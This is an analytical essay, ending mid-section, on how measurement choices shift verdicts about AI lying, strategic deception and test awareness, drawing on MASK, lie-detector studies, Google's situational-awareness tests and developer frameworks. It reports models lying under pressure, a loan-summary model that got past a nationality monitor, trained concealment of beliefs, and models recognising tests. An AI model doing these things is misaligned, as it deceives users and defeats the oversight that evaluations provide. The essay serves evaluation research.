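Only one of the three raters gave grades that lead to "highly implausible", but the study received that verdict because the team took a majority vote on each kind of validity separately. If the team had first applied the rule to each rater's grades and then voted on the verdicts, the result would have been "weakly implausible". The property as a whole could not then have received the strict verdict, because no other study could support it.

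The raters were unanimous on 60% of the 75 grades. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance was only 0.24, partly because the raters chose "caution" so often. A measure better suited to such lopsided ratings was 0.67.

The disagreement over strictness is partly about what terms mean. Suppose a model recognises a safety test because it saw the questions in training. Someone who cares about whether the model can behave differently in tests might call that situational awareness, while someone who takes the term to mean working out one's circumstances would call it memory. The first person has less reason to rate a study lower for failing to rule out memorisation.

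The rating for strategic deception varied less. Of the seven studies on it, four provided weak evidence that models deceive strategically, one provided weak evidence that they don't, and two were speculative. Strategic deception was rated "weakly plausible" under both normal and strict grading and could reach "highly plausible" under generous grading. Agency ranged from "speculative" to "highly plausible". Situational awareness was the only property for which the direction of the evidence changed.

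Uuk and colleagues covered models released up to mid-2025, so their evidence was already a generation behind the most capable models when they wrote. It is a poor guide to whether current models have situational awareness, but it still shows how much a verdict can depend on the graders, which remains a problem as models improve.

### Thresholds without numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, supported by quotations and reasons. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

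Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on whether their frameworks stated risk thresholds in numbers. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives someone who is trying to cause harm. Without a numerical threshold, a company can decide after seeing a test result whether it is large enough to matter. For example, if a model raised beginners' success at a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 15%, the company could call that a five-point change and dismiss it, or call it a 50% increase and add safeguards.

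One of the more measurable thresholds, from OpenAI, applies when a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Someone still has to decide what counts as a generation and how many months "several" means. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that less than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

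The frameworks had especially little detail on the risk of losing control of a model, for which deception and situational awareness matter most. Google DeepMind called its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not give them explicit criteria for acceptable risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because nobody yet knows which measures would work.

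Their scores have limits as evidence. A company gets credit for stating a threshold even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model, and the scores don't measure whether the company follows its own framework. The criteria are also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the documents have since changed. For example, the team scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

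### Vagueness and motive

Most of the benchmarks in the reviews come from academic research, and academics usually have no model to defend, so these findings are not good evidence that developers keep definitions vague to protect their models. If academics leave a property undefined or use a contested definition more than half the time, a developer who does the same isn't behaving unusually. Haste, habit and the difficulty of the subject could explain why both groups do it.

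The five companies that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier (OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) took the top five places in the part of the framework assessment that covers thresholds, though they scored only between 21% and 28%. Simple self-interest doesn't explain this ranking either, because the companies with the most capable models are the likeliest to reach a threshold soon and so have the most to gain from a vague one. Larger safety teams or closer public attention might explain their lead.

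Changes to definitions over time are more suspicious. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had two thresholds for cyberattacks, with quantitative benchmarks. A later version merged them into one, with a less precise definition. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might make such a change because it learned that the original wording was badly calibrated, but that outsiders can't tell this apart from a weakened commitment unless the company explains its reasons.

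Some of the evidence also comes from developers, who published it against their apparent interest. One study that Uuk and colleagues counted as evidence of strategic deception was a report Anthropic published on its own website. This shows that companies publish some of their unfavourable findings, though they may not publish all of them.

The reviews also leave out most of the documents in which a biased choice of definition would matter most. Bean and colleagues say their sample omits benchmarks that industry laboratories release without formal peer review, and Stelling and colleagues deliberately excluded system cards. To find a bias, researchers would have to compare the definitions in those documents with outsiders' definitions of the same property, and check whether the developer's model would have passed under both.

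## Experiments on honesty and deception under different definitions

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions and gets these results (the numbers are invented). In 70 answers, the model says something that it believes and that is true. In 10, it says something that it believes but that is false. In 12, it contradicts its own belief and says something false. It evades the other 8 questions. The developer will accept a failure rate of up to 15%, and has at least four ways to calculate it:

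| What counts as a failure | Calculation | Failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, out of all answers | 12 / 100 | 12% | Pass |
| Lies, out of direct answers | 12 / 92 | 13% | Pass |
| Lies and evasions | 20 / 100 | 20% | Fail |
| False statements | 22 / 100 | 22% | Fail |

The choice of definition also affects which changes to the model look like improvements. If the developer teaches the model the ten facts it had wrong, its rate of false statements falls from 22% to 12% and it passes, although it lies as often as before. If the model instead learns to evade the 12 questions it lied about, its rate of lies falls to zero, but its combined rate of lies and evasions stays at 20%.

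### Honesty tests that tracked general ability

TruthfulQA, an older benchmark, counts a model's false statements in response to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers often used it in experiments on truthfulness and deception. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether benchmarks like this one measured anything beyond general ability. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

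They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's value on this component as its capability score and compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

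TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 81.2% with general capability, so the test ranked models much as another test of general ability would. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5% with each other. A test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model repeats the answer its user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8% with general capability, so more capable models tended to do worse. Both tests arguably measure honesty. Based on these figures, a developer could expect a more capable model to look more honest than its predecessor on TruthfulQA but less honest on the sycophancy test.

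The correlation doesn't prove that TruthfulQA measured only knowledge, because the more capable models might also have been more honest. The results for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, are easier to interpret. Suppose one model is 60% confident in its answers to yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so both have a root-mean-square calibration error of 0. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first model and a better (lower) 0.09 for the second, because the second model knows more.

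Ren and colleagues found that chat models' accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with their Brier scores but only 20.1% with their calibration errors. A developer could use either measure to support a claim about how well its model conveys uncertainty, but only the Brier score would almost always improve as its models became more accurate.

Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for using an unsuitable safety measure from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. BBQ includes some questions that the context answers and others that it leaves open. Google DeepMind reported results on the answerable questions, which BBQ's makers had included for comparison. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, compared with −37.3% for the open ones. Ren and colleagues call this a mistake, and their evidence doesn't show whether the company knew that results on the open questions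 would be less flattering.

### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. Some of its researchers also worked on *Safetywashing*.

Each test case concerns a factual claim, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. To find out what a model believes, the testers ask about the claim three times in a neutral setting and then ask two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, they treat the belief as genuine. In a separate conversation, they pressure the model to say something else, for example by asking it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood or by giving it a role in which the truth would be awkward. In about a quarter of the cases, the prompt supplies the relevant fact, and the testers assume the model believes it.

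Another model then identifies the claim in the answer. The answer counts as a lie if this claim differs from the tested model's belief, and as honest if it matches, even if the belief is wrong. Cases in which the tested model evades the question or has no consistent belief count as neither, but they raise the honesty score because it is the percentage of cases without a lie.

Among the models tested, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs but to be less honest. Training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Grok-2, from xAI, held correct beliefs in 72.5% of cases and lied in 63.0%, while Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model from Meta, held correct beliefs in 33.6% and lied in 21.5%. Grok-2 would therefore rank far above Llama 2 7B on a test of accuracy but far below it on a test of honesty.

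To check the labels, the team asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt intended to remove the pressure. Its non-evasive answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of cases.

According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, contributors wrote the pressure prompts adversarially against seven models of the time. The test therefore concentrates on situations that tend to produce lies, so the lie rates don't estimate how often models lie to ordinary users. This focus is useful for comparing models but makes any absolute limit on the lie rate somewhat arbitrary.

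### The same models under other scoring rules

Such limits matter in practice, since xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework. *The MASK Benchmark* includes enough detail to score the same models in several ways. Besides the usual rate of lies over all cases, it reports a stricter one, for which the team ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. Dividing the usual number of lies by the number of direct answers, honest or not, gives a third rate. All figures in the table are percentages:

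| Model | Correct beliefs | Lies, all cases | Lies, direct answers only | Lies in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 26.6 | 35.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 44.5 | 67.1 | 63.0 |
| Grok-2 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 81.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 28.0 | 56.5 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.1 | 48.5 | 35.8 |

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it lies less than 50% of the time. GPT-4o passes if the developer counts all cases but fails under either of the other rules. Of the 32 models with published results, 24 pass when the rate covers all cases but fail when it covers only direct answers. Of the 29 models that the team also ran ten times, 16 pass on a single run but fail on ten runs.

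The choice of definition looks especially important with a 50% limit because many of the models had lie rates just below it. With a 30% limit, switching from all cases to direct answers would change the verdict on 11 of the 32 models. With a 10% limit, it would change none, because every model would fail under both definitions. So a developer gains most from choosing the definition when its model's lie rate is close to the limit.

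Comparisons between models can also change depending on whether the lying rate is measured over all cases or only direct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied about equally often over all cases, at 26.6% and 28.0%. But Claude gave a direct answer in about three-quarters of cases and Llama in only half, so 36% of Claude's direct answers were lies, compared with 56% of Llama's.

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the best honesty score of the 32 models tested on MASK, but it also gave the smallest share of honest answers, 13.9%. In most of the other cases, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Under MASK's definition, a model can't lie about something if it holds no belief about it. Scale Labs acknowledges that the honesty score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear.

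This rule affects the finding that honesty falls as models get larger. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains that a case without a consistent belief counts as "not a lie" in the honesty score and as an error in the accuracy score. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so their accuracy would rise and their honesty score would fall even if they were no more willing than small models to contradict their beliefs.

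The MASK team checked for this by excluding the cases without a consistent belief. The negative correlation between honesty and computing power became weaker but didn't disappear. When they combined this exclusion with the ten-run rule, they found no correlation. In a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, they said they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines. That conclusion is consistent with all of their measures, whereas the claim that larger models lie more depends on the scoring rule.

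A stricter belief check also makes the same model look more honest, because it finds fewer beliefs and therefore fewer lies. According to the replication, another user discovered that a public version of MASK checked beliefs more strictly than the original, and its maintainer then fixed the fault.

Newer models have done much better on the benchmark. The top two on Scale's leaderboard score about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95%. In the replication, most of the seven newer models fit the old pattern, in which models trained with more computing power lie more, but two are far more honest than the pattern predicts.

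When a model rarely lies, it matters little whether developers measure its lies as a share of all cases or only of direct answers. Scale Labs report that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses across models. If that holds for a model with a score of 96%, it lies in 4% of all cases and in about 5–6% of direct answers, so the two measures would lead to the same result under most pass limits. But if the developer also counted evasions and missing beliefs as failures, the failure rate would be 29–39%. Whether that would be fair depends on why the model didn't answer. Declining to write disinformation is good behaviour, but evading a question to hide a security breach might mislead someone as much as a lie.

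A developer can also keep the definition and change the test conditions. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% normally and 82% when it reasons at length before answering. In the original experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12.2%. Either change could push a model's score past a limit, and both are defensible if customers will use the model under the same conditions.

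### Lying and strategic deception

A model can contradict its beliefs without trying to fool anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), focuses on strategic deception, which requires an intent to mislead. The researchers accept that other misleading behaviour, such as flattery, can do harm. But a developer can find flattery with ordinary tests and train the model to do less of it, whereas a strategic deceiver might adapt to the tests.

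Researchers need confidently labelled examples of strategic deception to test methods of detecting it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples, partly because simple reflexes can look like strategy. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs based on a theory of what an opponent will think.

Many cases are harder to classify. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may be pretending to need the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

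The same ambiguity arises with a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say further investigation is needed to know.

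Roleplay causes a different problem, and MASK is one of Smith and colleagues' main examples. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been a security incident, and the president arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, meets the president's eyes and says the documents are safe. MASK would label this a lie because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to deceive anyone, because it seemed to be writing fiction.

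Several Google models were asked whether they would expect to meet prompts like MASK's in real use. Larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts implausible, and most of the models rated them much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. This evidence is suggestive, but the questions may have raised doubts that the model didn't have while playing the agent.

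Possible roleplay also weakens MASK's check on its labels. An actor who has played a liar will agree afterward that the lines were false. So when GPT-4o labels its earlier statement false, that statement could have been either a lie or part of a roleplay.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and after a MASK scenario, simply asking it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, though a tester who had asked about its identity in a neutral setting would count it as a lie.

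Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. They are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so the same answer can fit several combinations of the two. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, and suggest studying agents that act as well as talk. A coding agent's actions can contradict its report, which is evidence that a chatbot's words alone can't provide.

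A developer whose model fails MASK could use these arguments to say the model was only acting. That might be true, but the developer could say the same about almost any invented scenario. A developer that excuses lies on these grounds should also be wary of honest answers in scenarios the model may have regarded as fiction. Roleplay can also do real harm, for instance if a company gives a sales agent a persona and the agent misleads a customer while in character.

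*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, defines deception without referring to intent. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads someone to form a belief that conflicts with the system's own, and to act reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the system. The loan model plausibly deceived its monitor in this sense, whether by plan or by habit, because the monitor let its summaries through and the model earned its reward. A test for false statements might find nothing wrong with those summaries. The fictional agent's assurance to the president would probably not count as deception, because no real person believed it. The definition is harder to apply outside training, where it is less clear what benefits a model.

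### Testing for lies instead

Another way to avoid judging intent is to look only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. A belief about a plain fact is easier to check than a motive, because testers can ask about the fact in different words or set tasks that depend on it. Smith and colleagues consider this approach promising, since a deceiver needs to be able to say things it knows are false. But a test for lies misses deception by omission or through true but misleading statements. Smith and colleagues also point out that reflexes, roleplay and changing beliefs make lies hard to label.

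Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopted this definition in *Did you lie?* and found the same shortage of clear examples. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively. For most, they found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. The models' creators had usually checked only that the behaviour occurred.

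They then trained 13 models that revealed a belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. Some of these models tailored their advice to the user's gender but said they didn't know it when asked. To check that the reasoning wasn't just another trained habit, the researchers gave the models new tasks in which the hidden belief would affect the answer. The models that concealed a user's gender acted on it in 60–78% of these tasks.

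Lie detectors' accuracy varied widely with the kind of lie. When researchers told models to lie or put them in situations that encouraged it, three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Their accuracies fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. A developer could therefore report that its lie detector works well or barely works, depending on which lies it chose for the test.

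A fourth detector, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to selecting models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They also argue that testing lie detectors is circular more generally, because a researcher must establish what a model believes to prove that it is lying, and doing so is itself a form of lie detection. Tests therefore tend to include only lies that someone can already detect, and success on those may not carry over to others. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open-source models. On cases unlike the training data, these detectors barely beat models that were only given instructions, and larger models given only instructions often did better.

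A model's written reasoning gives the clearest evidence of intent when it includes a plan to mislead. But if a developer counts only deception with a written plan, any other deception will be counted as honest. The measured rate of deception would then fall if the model wrote down less of its reasoning, even if it misled people just as often.

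## Situational awareness under different tests

Testers measure a model's situational awareness mainly by asking it questions about itself and its circumstances, giving it tasks that it can finish only by using such knowledge, or asking it to tell tests from real use. A model can do well at one of these and badly at another, so the choice of test can determine whether a developer reports that its model has situational awareness.

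### Questions about itself

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, uses written questions to test seven components of situational awareness. For example, one set of 400 questions tests whether a model can work out if it is currently under its developer's oversight. The score is the percentage of correct answers. A high score means the model can answer such questions when asked, but not that it would notice the same facts unprompted or act on them.

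*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares how a model learns about its situation in a questionnaire and in an office. A questionnaire might tell the model outright that a new version will replace it tomorrow. An agent working in an office would have to learn this from one email among lunch plans, gossip and a fire safety policy. The paper criticizes questionnaires about safety and values, but the same objection applies to questions about awareness.

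A correct answer can also come from memorized text. Cotra compared situational awareness to arithmetic, where small models had memorized facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and larger ones seemed to use something closer to a method. She expected no sharp line between the two stages.

Uuk and colleagues, whose overall verdict on situational awareness reversed depending on how strict the grading was, consider this confound the central weakness of the studies that found it. They also note that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the dataset may partly measure general ability.

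One way to check for memorization is to reword the questions. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded the 400 oversight questions. Even neutral paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 36 models tested, while some other models improved. A model that understood its circumstances should not depend so much on the wording. But language models are often sensitive to wording even when they haven't memorized anything, so the result doesn't show that memorization was the cause.

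### Acting on what it knows

In Google DeepMind's 11 tests from 2025, a model works as an agent on a computer and must discover facts about its own setup and use them to get past an obstacle. Its score is the number of tasks it completes. The company used the results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the situational awareness it would need to do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that nine of the 11 tasks depend on the agent realizing that it must change a configuration file to finish. Another involves repairing a broken tool, and the last involves finding information in logs. They also found that DeepMind never precisely defined the "basic" situational awareness the tests were supposed to detect.

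Although memorized text can inflate scores on written questions, a lack of other skills can lower scores on these agent tasks. An agent may fail because it gives up early or uses its tools badly, or it may understand its situation but not act on it. Most of the tasks also last a single session, whereas a deployed agent with a memory could work out its circumstances over weeks. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately support the claim that current models don't reliably do what these tasks require, but only weakly support the claim that they lack basic situational awareness.

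Google ran the same tests on its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model solved three of the 11 situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google judged that it had not reached the relevant capability level. The tests still had no explicit criteria for accepting a risk, so readers can't tell how many challenges the model would have had to solve to change that judgment.

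The score of three out of 11, or 27%, depends on treating all the tasks as equally informative. Weighting the three kinds of task equally instead would give a score between 11%, if the model solved only configuration tasks, and 70%, if it solved both of the unusual tasks and one configuration task.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro in machine-learning research and misalignment but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Requiring consistency is a more lenient test of a dangerous ability than the rule OpenAI used for simulated network attacks, under which one success in 16 tries would have been enough.

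### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real conversations from 61 sources and asked models to identify the tests. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. A high score means that a model can recognise a test when asked, which is a narrower ability than understanding its own circumstances.

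*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) updated the test with 746 transcripts and measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest AUROC, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.89. Google had cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures on the configuration tasks as evidence that it lacked basic situational awareness, yet its score here was well above chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google considered too inconsistent, scored 0.87.

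These results are compatible because recognising a test and working around a configuration file are different abilities. Google's tests are more relevant to whether an agent could exploit its surroundings, and the transcript test to whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. But a reader who saw only one result, labelled "situational awareness", could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other ability.

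Whether a model rates a transcript as a test can depend more on the wording of the question than on the model. GPT-5.4 rated 0–5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, which could be to get a practical task done or to measure the model, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the interaction came from. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of realistic, useful work.

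For each model, Li and colleagues therefore chose the questions, up to five out of 20, that best brought out its ability. Using Needham and colleagues' fixed set instead could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. A tester could also change the scores by including more real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5, because every model Li and colleagues checked rated these the most like real use.

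Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

### One model, several verdicts

Nayan and colleagues measured up to 37 openly available models in several ways. Their results for one of these, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, could support almost any verdict:

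| Test | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Telling test chats from real ones | AUROC 0.68 | Some awareness |
| The same, with format controlled | AUROC 0.51 | None |
| Oversight questions, original wording | 57.5% correct | Slight awareness |
| Oversight questions, reworded | 33.8% correct | None |
| Internal activity on reworded questions | AUROC at least 0.98 | Very strong awareness |

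The prompts for the second row included some real requests that looked like benchmark questions and some tests that looked like casual chat. Gemma no longer succeeded on these prompts because it had mostly been classifying anything in a benchmark format as a test.

For the last row, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to distinguish the two types of question using the model's internal activity. The probe still worked on the reworded questions that the model itself got wrong. This shows that the model contained information about the difference, but not that it understood this information as "I am in a test", because a probe can use anything that distinguishes two groups of prompts. The information can still affect behaviour. When the researchers amplified a similar signal in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, its answers changed on three tasks, whereas random changes of the same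 size had no such effect.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less swayed by the framing of a harmful request (−0.79). Their success at recognising transcripts was not significantly related to their score once format was controlled (−0.18) or to the strength of the internal signal (−0.11). If all these tests measured one property, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. For these models, then, "situational awareness" is not a single quantity that a better test would measure more accurately. The leading models are much larger, and their abilities might go together more closely.

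### What system cards count

In their own reports, developers usually measure how often a model noticed it was being tested during tests for something else. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that these reports use different metrics, some for a model's internal representations and others for its outputs or actions.

The simplest way to measure situational awareness is to count a model's remarks about being in a test. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The measured rate depends on which remarks count. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox, and gives higher grades to more confident statements. If a model made a hedged remark in 30 of 100 transcripts and a confident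 one in another five, its rate of awareness would be 35% with hedged remarks included and 5% without them.

Counting remarks also misses anything the model doesn't write down. In Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs. Models that don't reason in writing mentioned them less than 1% of the time, although their behavior didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware.

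Developers can look for this unspoken awareness in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to use tools of this kind, and Anthropic devoted a section of its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview to measuring awareness that the model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that card, gives the results for individual turns in the model's conversations:

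| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Counting the model's remarks identified awareness in 1.1% of turns, while examining its internal activity identified it in 6.8%, or 16.2% if unclear cases count. Both methods identified awareness in only 0.3% of turns, so the internal method missed most of the turns with such remarks. It therefore isn't simply a more sensitive version of counting remarks, and at least one of the two methods makes many mistakes.

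The notes also report that in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This could be compatible with the figure of 6.8% of turns. If each turn had an independent 6.8% chance of showing internal signs, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn.

A third approach compares artificial scenarios with real ones. In an account of Anthropic research from May 2026, Live in the Future reports signs of unspoken awareness in 26% of coding-benchmark problems and 16% of tests involving destructive code, but in less than 1% of real conversations. This contrast suggests that the internal method responds to something about tests, possibly just their format, rather than raising false alarms at random.

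Comparisons of a model's behaviour under different labels are harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different labels. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the unlabelled requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Since both labels lowered compliance, the drop under the grader label may not mean that the models were behaving well because they were being tested. The results also depended on the scoring method. When a language model graded the answers, 21 of 140 comparisons between labelled and unlabelled requests showed a significant effect, but only one did when the researchers searched the same answers for keywords.

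### Which result suits the developer

A low score on a situational awareness test supports a developer's claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and it makes the model's good results on other tests more believable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a tracked capability level, and it automatically counts a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk.

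*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example of how large the second benefit can be. Suppose a coding model is equally likely to be safe or misaligned, and a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If a misaligned model would behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, passing 1,000 tests without a fault lowers the odds that the model is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the same record leaves the odds even.

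The same arithmetic roughly shows how much awareness is too much. If a misaligned model recognised 29% of the tests, the other 710 would still lower the odds of misalignment to about 1 in 1,250. If it recognised 99%, only ten tests would be informative, and the probability of misalignment would fall only from 50% to about 47%. A rate of 29% might therefore be tolerable, unless the model recognises the tests for the most serious misbehaviour more often than the rest. Recognition may also matter less than this example assumes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

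A high situational awareness score can help a developer whose model has misbehaved in a test. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences, so the developer could dismiss the result as unrealistic. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so developers will be working to increase an ability whose absence they cite as evidence of safety.

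Anthropic has sometimes treated awareness as a reason to trust its own tests less. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), the company withheld full results from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. Withholding the results would serve the company's interest only if they were bad, so this policy is hard to judge without seeing them. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

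Anthropic mostly chose measures that go against its interest in a low score. It added internal measurements that found more awareness than the model's remarks showed, and it called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized" in its Mythos 5 card. The company still had to decide how much awareness was acceptable. According to the notes on the Mythos Preview card, it considered 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to believe it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

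Google's choice fits its interest better, since models that could recognise tests fairly well scored low on Google's tests. But the company published the tests about six months before it reported Gemini 3 Pro's results, so it can't have designed them around that model's score. It also released them for others to use. Google had discretion mainly over the verdict, because it had not said in advance how many of the 11 challenges a model had to solve to reach the level.

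## How developers' own reports define honesty and deception

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned honesty into a number and made the release of its Grok models depend on it. In August 2025 it set a limit: a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, the benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers in a neutral setting. By July 2026 the company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, no longer treated the result as pass or fail, and it reported a lie rate of 0.67% on a revised test. It dated its model cards and frameworks, so outsiders can partly reconstruct what it knew when it made each change.

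### What xAI counted as a lie

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines lying as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true". But xAI used the usual scoring rule of the MASK benchmark, which doesn't check whether the model meant anyone to believe the statement. A model playing a dishonest character could therefore count as lying under the scoring rule but not under the definition.

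xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) made a rate of "less than 1 out of 2" a condition for deployment. That is more lenient than it sounds. With the usual share of evasions and missing beliefs, a model that lies in 49% of all cases is lying in 65–75% of its direct answers. The limit also lay well inside the normal range for the time. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its makers reported that models lied in 20–60% of cases.

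### What xAI knew when it set the limit

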